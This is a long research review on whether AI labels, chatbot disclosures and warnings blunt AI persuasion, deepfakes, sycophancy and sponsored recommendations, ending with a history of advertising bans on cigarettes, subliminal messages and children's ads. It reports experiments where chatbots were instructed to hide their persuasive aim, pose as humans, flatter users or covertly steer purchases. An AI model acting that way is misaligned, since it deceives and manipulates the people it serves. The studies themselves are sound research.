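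In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but barely changed readers' support for the policy it discussed. The 3,861 British participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, which represents the public better than the paid volunteers in most of these studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 4% of the scale and interest in the policy by 3%. The study had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the article persuaded anyone.

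A reader can doubt the author and still accept the argument. If college sports bring in billions of dollars, that is an equally good reason to pay the athletes whether a person or an AI points it out.

Small losses of credibility would also be very hard to detect in people's opinions. The readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment rated the messages' accuracy at about 64 out of 100. If a label lowered that rating by 3 points, roughly as it did for headlines, and persuasion fell in proportion, the messages' 9.35-point effect on opinions would shrink by about 0.44 points. The researchers planned on 1,500 people to detect a 3-point difference in opinions. By the same calculation, they would have needed about 70,000 to detect a 0.44-point difference.

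| Study | What carried the AI label | Credibility | Willingness to share | Opinion on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Slightly lower | Not measured | No clear change |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Slightly lower | Slightly lower, but less certain | Not measured |
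| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading images | Lower | No clear change | Not measured |
| Lin and Zhang | Science posts | Lower if true, higher if false | Not measured | Not measured |

### Videos that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is a video that AI has made or altered so that someone appears to say or do something they never did. Its influence probably depends almost entirely on viewers thinking it is real, so a label should reduce its influence more than it would reduce that of an argument.

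Labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive but does not remove its effect. In Clark and Lewandowsky's (2026) *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say. In the second experiment, viewers of the deepfake gave an average rating of 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 if they first read that the video was a known deepfake. A comparison group, who watched a version with noise covering the incriminating words, gave an average of −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect.

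Viewers who didn't believe the warning accounted for only part of the remaining 37%. In each of the three experiments, the researchers looked separately at people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake.

- In the first experiment, 54% of these 52 viewers still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of the comparison group.
- In the second, 45% of 47 did, compared with 10%.
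- The third used a different video, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Half of the 30 British viewers who knew it was fake still relied on it, compared with 83% of people who saw a genuine version without a warning.

The groups were small. Carter was also an invented character, so some viewers may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge. They knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas a voter who sees a fake video of a real politician usually already knows something about that politician.

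A larger study found similar results. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a fictional politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered judgements of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

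Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in the story. People know that somebody hit the victim, and the fake witness supplied the only suspect, so they keep relying on that answer until they have a better one. If this is right, a warning would work better with an account of what really happened, which an "AI-generated" label doesn't provide.

### Content without a label

Labelling some content could make people trust unlabelled content more, if they assume someone has checked it. The evidence is divided. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, even when half of the AI-written headlines had no label.

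Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, did find one for images. They asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge claims in social media posts, some with AI-made pictures and some with pictures made by people. Among those who saw labels on AI images, three things changed:

- They were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. They correctly judged such a claim false 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none.
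- They were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.
- They were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with pictures made by people.

People seem to have read the label as a judgment on the claim, and its absence as a mild endorsement. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Images may differ from headlines because people treat a photograph as proof that something happened. An old photograph with a false caption is a common form of misinformation, and a system that labels only AI images would not label it.

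Vague warnings have a different side effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded viewers only that deepfakes exist, the viewers were no more likely to think the video was fake, but they became less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video was genuine.

### What a label can do

Labels are most useful for showing where something came from. Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment said the "AI-generated" label helped them understand how an image was made more than the "false" label did. That information is valuable when people are being deceived about the source. A deepfake from March 2022 showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, and the video is useless as propaganda if viewers know he never said it. A label on the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments would have revealed that the rape victim and trauma counsellor who seemed to be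 writing were invented, even if the arguments had remained almost as persuasive.

An AI label on an honest-looking argument achieves much less. It does not show whether the claims are true, who paid for the message or what the sponsor wants. When the content is false, labelling it false works better. In the headline experiments, that label had more than three times the effect of the AI label. But someone has to check the claim first, which takes longer than detecting or declaring AI use.

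Even tracing where content came from is difficult. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that most social media platforms rely on users to declare realistic AI content, which someone running a covert campaign has no reason to do. Several platforms also check for a signed record that some AI tools attach to their files, but taking a screenshot removes it.

Wrongly labelling a genuine message can also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their deepfake warning on a genuine video of the confession, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A corrupt official caught on a real recording would benefit from that error, or from falsely claiming that the recording was a deepfake.

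Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the Gallegos experiment, recommends considering measures beyond labels, such as teaching media literacy and having platforms spread AI-generated content less widely. The experiment tested neither measure, and the second goes further than disclosure because it would restrict the message's reach.

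The effect of labels may also change as people get used to AI. In the British study, 53% of those asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. When Wang and colleagues first explained what it was, the label reduced the article's credibility less. This suggests the small penalty will shrink as AI becomes ordinary. However, a moving life story loses much of its point if the reader knows nobody lived it, and Gallegos and colleagues think labels could matter more if AI persuaders move from facts towards personal, human-sounding appeals.

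## Do notices in a chatbot conversation protect the user?

A chatbot's notice can appear before the conversation and stay on screen until it ends, whereas a reader sees the label on a written message once. But a notice that only identifies the chatbot as an AI seems to give no protection to people who already know that, and nearly everyone in these experiments did. Telling people that the chatbot is trying to change their minds can halve its effect on their political opinions, but similar warnings have done much less against flattery and sponsored recommendations.

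### What the chatbot is, and what it is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to lead with facts and evidence and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. These instructions had worked best in the large British study of 2025. The researchers described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

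The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice differed:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The identity group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which stated that they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the notice throughout the chat.
- The intent group's card had the same notice but added that the chatbot's instructions were to change their opinion. It named the policy, described the method and quoted the instructions, including the order to hide the goal. The banners repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

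Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the identity group and 6.3 in the intent group.

A study can easily miss a small effect, so the similarity of the first two figures doesn't by itself prove that the identity notice was useless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points (0.15 standard deviations) would be too small to matter. They then tested separately whether the notice could have reduced or increased persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and the data ruled out both. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the difference between the groups was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 points less persuasion to 2.1 points more. The notice therefore removed at most about a sixth of the effect.

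In the identity group, 97.8% of people remembered the AI label afterwards. They learned nothing from it, because people could already tell what they were talking to. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% said they had talked with an AI chatbot when asked, and 29.5% even remembered seeing an AI label.

The intent disclosure gave people new information, and in the partial estimates for individual policies, it reduced persuasion on all 60. People in the intent group were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they argued back more. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the control group. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so the disclosure didn't work by annoying people into ending it early.

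They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable than the identity group did and were more willing to see it penalised, in both cases by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. A campaign that expects this reaction has a reason not to use a persuasive chatbot, much as advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments turned down conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose. The same reaction could put off a health agency with an honest case to make.

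### From the laboratory to an app

A disclosure like this could probably at most halve the shift in opinion among people who go through with the conversation, because few real notices will hold anyone's attention for ten seconds. If only 30% of users take in the disclosure, and their opinions move by 6.3 points while everyone else's move by 12.6, the average shift is 10.7 points (0.3 × 6.3 + 0.7 × 12.6).

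That calculation slightly understates the disclosure's effect, because the 6.3 points is an average over the whole intent group, and only 79.1% of that group could recall what the disclosure revealed. If it had no effect on the others, its effect on people who took it in must have been larger than the average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that effect at about 8.6 points, which would make the average shift among all users 10.0 points. With either figure, around four-fifths or more of the persuasion would remain, even though the disclosure works well on people who take it in.

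Participants also saw the card only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that habituation may weaken its effect.

The experiment may also understate the benefit because participants were paid to stay and had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card of either kind, only 15 quit before the chat began. Someone at home who reads that a chatbot is there to change their opinion can close the window and avoid its influence entirely.

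A bigger problem is that the researchers wrote both the instructions and the card, which ensured that the disclosure was true. A real campaign could instead describe its purpose as "sharing information about housing". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit. An audit of instructions would still miss a slant that a company had trained into the model.

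The chatbot also had no information about which notice a participant had seen. The people running a real campaign would know, and could push harder on users who had been warned, as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment did.

### Does the warning have to be specific?

The intent card combined a purpose, a method and an instruction to conceal, so the experiment can't show which mattered. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried a simpler warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. It did not reveal that the chatbot in the experiment was doing so.

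Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the attitude change chatbots caused by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The chatbots discussed housing in one experiment and 15 political questions in the other, where some warnings also told participants which side the chatbot would argue for. These specific warnings reduced the shift by 3.5 points and the general ones by 3.2, a difference well within chance. Both estimates were imprecise, so knowing the chatbot's side might still help a little.

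This is encouraging for lawmakers, because a general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the warning was always relevant. If every chatbot carried the warning, it would mostly appear in conversations without persuasion, such as requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, and users would have good reason to start ignoring it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning didn't just make them suspicious of everything. They didn't test whether it also weakens persuasion that benefits people.

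Another experiment suggests that a notice might protect the user. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side, reduced the chatbot's correction of these beliefs by 28%. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34% of the control group abandoned it entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning.

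Republicans and Democrats received opposite versions of this warning about the same chatbot, so the warning evidently didn't need to be accurate to work. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot tells voters could give them a similar warning. But almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained, even though the participants had become more argumentative. When people hear that a chatbot has an agenda, they seem to give its arguments less weight without dismissing them.

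### When people would otherwise think it is human

An identity notice might do more for someone who believes they are talking to a person. The evidence on this is split.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject. They introduced the chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5, and the label made no detectable difference. The likely reason is that the chatbot persuaded people with facts, which don't depend on who presents them. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations of this kind reduced belief more when the AI relied on factual argument than when it relied on rapport, stories or empathy.

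The "expert" disguise was not very convincing, however. In comments at the end, only 45% of the people who talked to it clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited Americans and Britons with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 dispute a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that each of them believed. Some participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Others were led to believe that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers had the chatbot reply slowly and make occasional spelling mistakes, and they ran the study only in office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy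 theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew it was an AI and about 13 among those who thought it was a person. The second group also considered the chatbot more neutral.

The researchers had expected the AI to do better because they thought people feel less judged by a machine. They suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of AI since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. Part of the gap may also come from the researchers' decision to exclude 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left a more trusting group in the human condition than in the AI one.

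If the finding holds, an identity notice removes much of the advantage a chatbot gains by posing as a person. That would apply to a fake Reddit user or an automated caller with a human voice, but not to someone who has opened ChatGPT on purpose. The notice would also weaken persuasion for good ends, as it did here, but a health agency that relies on pretending to be a trainee social worker has little claim to that advantage.

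### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by flattering them and taking their side even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each conversation ran for eight turns.

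One group saw no notice, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest stated that the chatbot was AI and not human. The next warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest repeated that warning and added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

The identity notice again had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two flattery warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their desire to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings had no clear effect on how far people thought they had been in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

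The paper describes this as a gap between how people see the AI and how it influences them, but the gap is narrower than the title implies. With the strongest warning, people's sense of being in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 fall in one measure of trust, though only the trust result was statistically significant. A modest benefit for rightness remains possible, because the confidence interval extended to a reduction of 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding. For willingness to make amends, the estimated effect of the strongest warning was almost exactly zero, and the confidence interval ruled out a worthwhile gain.

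The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show how much of the flattery's influence survived the warnings. But it does make it unlikely that the warnings helped as much as the intent disclosure, which had a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but the difference seems real.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, whereas flattery works through feeling understood and cared for. Their data fit this, since none of the banners changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt. A voter who learns that a campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions can look for flaws in its arguments, but praise for behaving well isn't really an argument, and the pleasure of hearing it doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. The researchers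 cite earlier findings that flattery from humans affects people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere. They also mention the third-person effect, which would make users think the warning was meant for other people.

Another, simpler reason may be that people who discount what a chatbot says fall back on the opinion they already held. Disclosure is meant to protect that opinion from a campaign's chatbot, but in a quarrel it is often the same opinion that a flattering chatbot endorsed. The warning gives them a reason to doubt the chatbot but no reason to consider the other person's side.

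Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general as "may agree" and it worked, so vagueness probably doesn't explain why this warning failed. The personal subject isn't the only reason either, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of political discussions in which warnings also failed to stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident.

Flattery can mislead even a user who has no emotions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, but not how much. They still generally came to hold false beliefs more often than they did with a chatbot that made errors without flattering. When the flattery was heavy, they quickly detected it and became sceptical. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to guard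 against, because a general warning doesn't identify which answers to distrust. This result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that clearer thinking wouldn't be enough to make the warnings work.

### Sponsored recommendations

Advertising inside a chatbot's answers raises the same problem in a commercial form. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

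| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, plus an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

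The detection score is the percentage of books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Even with a warning beforehand and a label on each sponsored book, the score was only 35.1%.

The warning and labels together lowered the share who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true reduction could be between zero and about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave about two-thirds of the gap between the promoting chatbot and the neutral one. The comparison is also a little weaker than a normal randomised one, because the labelled version ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

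The transcripts suggest why the labels did so little. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also played down the alternatives. They attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones (a difference of 55 percentage points) and gave the unsponsored books much shorter descriptions. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did more of this. A "Sponsored" label marks only the book being promoted, so it doesn't show users that the chatbot is also steering them away from the others. In some conversations the chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

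In a policy debate, people can return to their previous opinion, but few people choosing a novel have an opinion on a book they've just heard of, and they came to the chatbot for a recommendation. They also lost little by being steered. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had talked to a promoting chatbot were about as likely to keep their choice as anyone else. After learning the purpose of the experiment, about 5% of participants in each of the promoting conditions switched from the book to the dollar. That included the people who had seen the labels all along, who had apparently not taken them to mean that the chatbot was steering them. Buyers might be more careful with a loan or an insurance policy, where ignoring a label would matter more.

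An older and much smaller experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put advertisements in a chatbot's answers for 179 people. Even with a disclosure, 49% noticed no advertising. The disclosure did lower trust in the chatbot. Without one, people rated answers with advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without them.

The neutral chatbot in the book experiment shows what a design restriction could achieve. It still put sponsored books first, a placement that could be sold to advertisers, but it described every book in its original wording. People picked a sponsored book only slightly more often than chance, so separating the advertisement from the advice removed almost all of the effect that labels had left. Salvi and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with audits of chatbots' instructions and limits on the techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

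### Reminders in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people may talk to one for months. In response to deaths by suicide linked to chatbots, New York and California require these apps to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. No published trial seems to have tested these reminders by randomly assigning which users receive them.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. Their argument, in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, starts from studies of people in relationships with chatbots. These people know their companion is software and become attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because software won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. On this view,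 a reminder repeats the reason some users find the chatbot easy to talk to.

They also worry that reminders could cause distress. A lonely person may take comfort from an AI companion and be sad that it isn't real, and a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation could make that person feel more alone. They fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

This opinion paper bases its argument about harm on plausible reasoning and a few tragic cases. Its argument that reminders won't work has better support. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew without any notice that they were talking to an AI. The mildest banner in the flattery experiment was in effect a permanent reminder that the chatbot wasn't human, and people who saw it felt as understood and cared for as people who didn't. But the participants in that experiment were new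 to the chatbot and had only one conversation with it. A reminder might matter more to someone who has lost track of the difference between a chatbot and a person after months of use, or to a young child who was never sure of it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. They don't want to abolish reminders. They also care about timing, because a reminder that is harmless during a chat about films could hurt someone who has just said they have nobody else to talk to. An app company could test different schedules on its users fairly easily, but it would have to watch closely for distress and be ready to stop. A fixed timer is the easiest rule to write into law and enforce, but it doesn't adjust to what the user has just said.

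## What had happened before governments banned a form of persuasion?

Governments have banned forms of persuasion for different reasons. The United States took cigarette commercials off the air after a warning on the pack had failed to cut smoking much. American broadcasters and regulators barred subliminal advertising although nobody had shown that it worked. Quebec and Sweden restrict advertising to children mainly because young children don't realise that an advertiser wants to persuade them. In all three cases, at least part of the audience could not have used a disclosure, the public lost little when the persuasion stopped, and officials could define what they were banning. Only the cigarette case involved severe harm and addiction.

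### Cigarettes on American radio and television

After a 1964 report by the US Surgeon General linked smoking to disease, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed health warnings on cigarette packs and in every cigarette advertisement. Congress required them only on packs, and from 1966 every pack carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The same law barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969, according to *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

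In December 1966, John Banzhaf asked a television station for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station said it had already covered the health risks, so Banzhaf complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that any station carrying cigarette commercials must also devote significant time to the case against smoking. It did not require equal time, and it limited the rule to cigarettes. The rule gave viewers opposing arguments without restricting tobacco companies' advertising or requiring them to disclose anything.

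The messages seem to have reduced smoking. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews studies of them. Most found that the messages lowered consumption per person, by amounts ranging from slight to 14%, though at least one found no separate effect.

By 1969, no tobacco company could stop advertising alone without losing customers to its rivals, yet the commercials obliged stations to keep airing anti-smoking messages that drove customers away. Judge Skelly Wright described this dilemma in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a case that radio stations brought in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia against the later ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. The FTC was also ready to require warnings in advertisements, and the FCC had proposed taking cigarette commercials off the air. Joseph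 Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, then suggested a law that would let the companies withdraw their commercials together without violating antitrust law.

Congress went further and banned cigarette commercials from January 1971. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-222* (1970) also strengthened the pack warning, delayed the FTC's plan for warnings in advertisements, and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The companies saved about $250 million in advertising costs, and most of the anti-smoking messages went off the air with the commercials. Warnings in newspaper and magazine advertisements followed by early 1972, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*.

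The United States, then, had tried only some milder measures before the ban, and not all of those had clearly failed. The court's majority thought Congress had convincing evidence that the pack label had not materially reduced smoking. The industry's own advertising code had proved hard to enforce, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*. But no regulator had tested a warning inside the commercials, because Congress had forbidden it, and the anti-smoking messages were apparently succeeding when Congress banned the commercials that were the reason for airing them.

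The audience was a better argument for banning cigarette advertising on television and radio. A child too young to read a cigarette pack can follow a television commercial. People also have to choose to read a printed advertisement, whereas a jingle reaches anyone in the room. An FTC survey found that teenage girls listened to the radio for an average of 5.3 hours a day. Cullman himself told senators that print was a more suitable place for cigarette advertising because its readers were more adult.

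### What happened to cigarette consumption

Wright's dissent gives these figures for total US consumption:

| Year | Cigarettes (billions) | On the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 549.2 | Commercials; FCC requires anti-smoking messages from June |
| 1968 | 545.7 | Commercials and anti-smoking messages |
| 1969 | 528.9 | Commercials and anti-smoking messages |
| 1970 | 536.4 | Commercials and anti-smoking messages |
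| 1971 | 546.0 (forecast) | No commercials; few anti-smoking messages |

Wright argued that smoking began to rise again as soon as anti-smoking messages left the air, but he dated the ban to January 1970, a year too early. Consumption rose by 1.4% in 1970, while stations were still broadcasting both cigarette ads and anti-smoking messages, so only the forecast for 1971 could reflect the ban.

Totals also grow with the population. Consumption per adult fell in every year of the anti-smoking messages. It fell from 4,259 cigarettes in 1965 to 3,985 in 1970, rose to 4,123 in 1975, four years into the ban, and fell to 3,851 in 1980, according to Infoplease's *Cigarette Consumption, United States, 1900-2011*.

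Researchers disagree more about the ban's role in this than about any other event in the Surgeon General's chapter. The economist Hamilton estimated that cigarette advertising had added 95 cigarettes per person per year and that anti-smoking messages had removed 531. Ending both would therefore add 436, about three times the actual rise between 1970 and 1975. If Hamilton was right, something else was holding smoking down.

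Another team thought companies had spent less on advertising and cut their prices. But by the mid-1970s, advertising spending was above its old level after inflation. Cigarettes did become cheaper in real terms for most of the 1970s, though the chapter links this to states holding back tax rises for fear of smuggling. Other studies found that broadcast bans reduced smoking a little, but none was designed to measure the effect on a generation of growing up without cigarette commercials.

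The ban probably did little to cut smoking in its first years, and losing the anti-smoking messages probably did some harm. Congress could have avoided that harm by paying for the messages or making the tobacco companies pay for them.

### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed messages such as "Eat Popcorn" onto a cinema screen during a film. Each flash lasted a three-thousandth of a second, too short for the audience to notice, and came every five seconds. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen 57% and Coca-Cola sales 18%, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

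Broadcasters acted before the government did. In November 1957 their national association asked its member stations not to use the technique, warning that it could frighten consumers and damage advertisers' credibility, and it later wrote a ban into its television code. The FCC hesitated. *Broadcasting Telecasting* (1957), a trade magazine, reported that the commission's chairman doubted it had full jurisdiction and that some of its engineers doubted television could show so brief a flash. In January 1958 FCC officials and members of Congress watched a programme with the popcorn message hidden in it. One senator joked that he wanted a hot dog, according to *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, an article by the 4A's, an advertising trade body.

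Vicary conceded in 1962 that he had too little data to be meaningful, and he eventually admitted inventing the results. *Subliminal Messages* (Schiller, 2017) describes an early broadcast test in which 150 of the 430 viewers who replied thought they had perceived the message, but only 20 identified it correctly. The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* reports that nobody has replicated a subliminal effect in advertising-like conditions, and that a 1996 analysis found a negligible effect.

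The FCC nevertheless issued a policy statement in 1974, after a complaint about a toy commercial containing the hidden words "Get it". The FCC called the technique deceptive and "contrary to the public interest", as quoted in Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* Congress never made subliminal advertising illegal, but a station that knowingly broadcasts it risks losing its licence at renewal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subliminal perception* (1979) still referred broadcasters to that statement in 2025.

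The FCC therefore objected to the concealment. Disclosure would do little to solve this problem, because a notice that a programme contains hidden messages wouldn't let viewers examine them. Making the message visible would turn it into an ordinary advertisement, so the ban hardly restricted honest advertisers.

The broadcasters' code covered only messages below the threshold of normal awareness, which viewers couldn't perceive. Soft lighting and cheerful music also affect viewers who never think about them, and a ban on every unnoticed influence would outlaw most advertising. If the FCC had gone that far, one could seriously object that officials had responded to a panic and could use the same reasoning to ban anything the public finds creepy. Concealment would be a poor ground for a ban without the limit to messages that viewers can't perceive.

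### Children

Advertisements for children are usually easy to see, but the youngest viewers don't understand what they are for. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the evidence for the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, and concluded that viewers need to be able to tell an advertisement from a programme and to recognise that the advertiser wants to persuade them and may therefore be biased.

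Children under four or five don't consistently tell programmes from commercials, even when the broadcaster announces that the programme "will be back after these messages". Slightly older children know that commercials are different, but mostly because they are shorter or funnier. Most children under seven or eight don't recognise that commercials are meant to persuade, so they tend to take an advertiser's claims as true.

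The announcement before the commercial break is a disclosure made especially for children, but it fails with the youngest because a label that says "advertisement" relies on persuasion knowledge they don't have yet. This may also be why Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship had less effect on children than on adults.

The evidence is weaker for children over eight. Sweden bans television advertising to children under 12. The law drew on research by Bjurström, who concluded in 1994 that most children reach a fuller understanding of advertising only at about 12. *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a review by the Advertising Association, a British industry body, points out that Bjurström also thought some children understood earlier. It adds that children may recognise persuasion before they can explain it, so studies that ask them to explain it could underestimate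 their understanding.

That is a fair criticism of the tests, but a child who recognises persuasion may still not resist it. Wilcox and colleagues found much less research on when children learn to allow for an advertiser's bias. Quebec's age limit of 13 and Sweden's of 12 rest partly on the assumption that children learn this several years after they learn to recognise persuasion, which is plausible but not well established.

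Another objection is that young children have no money, so their parents can refuse to buy what they ask for. Wilcox and colleagues reply that a single advertisement can create a preference, that children's requests influence what parents buy, and that refusals often cause arguments. These harms are small compared with lung cancer. The review also found strong associations between increases in unhealthy food advertising and childhood obesity, but Quebec's ban covers toys too, and that finding doesn't apply to them.

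The United States considered the same step twice. In the early 1970s the FCC considered a ban on advertising to young children but instead limited advertising time and practices that blur the line between programmes and commercials. Later in the decade the FTC considered banning all television advertising to young children. Congress, under pressure from broadcasters and advertisers, threatened the agency's funding, and the FTC dropped the proposal. Its final order still described young children's vulnerability as a public concern.

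### Prescription drugs

Most countries forbid companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. Among developed countries, only the United States and New Zealand allow it freely, according to *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter of the campaign group Public Citizen.

American law relies on risk disclosure to regulate drug advertising. Until 1997, a television advertisement for a drug had to include detailed information about side effects and precautions, which took so long to read out that few companies ran them. That year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to let companies state the main risks and direct viewers to a website, a telephone number or a printed insert for the rest. Spending on drug advertising to the public rose from about $1.3 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in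 2024.

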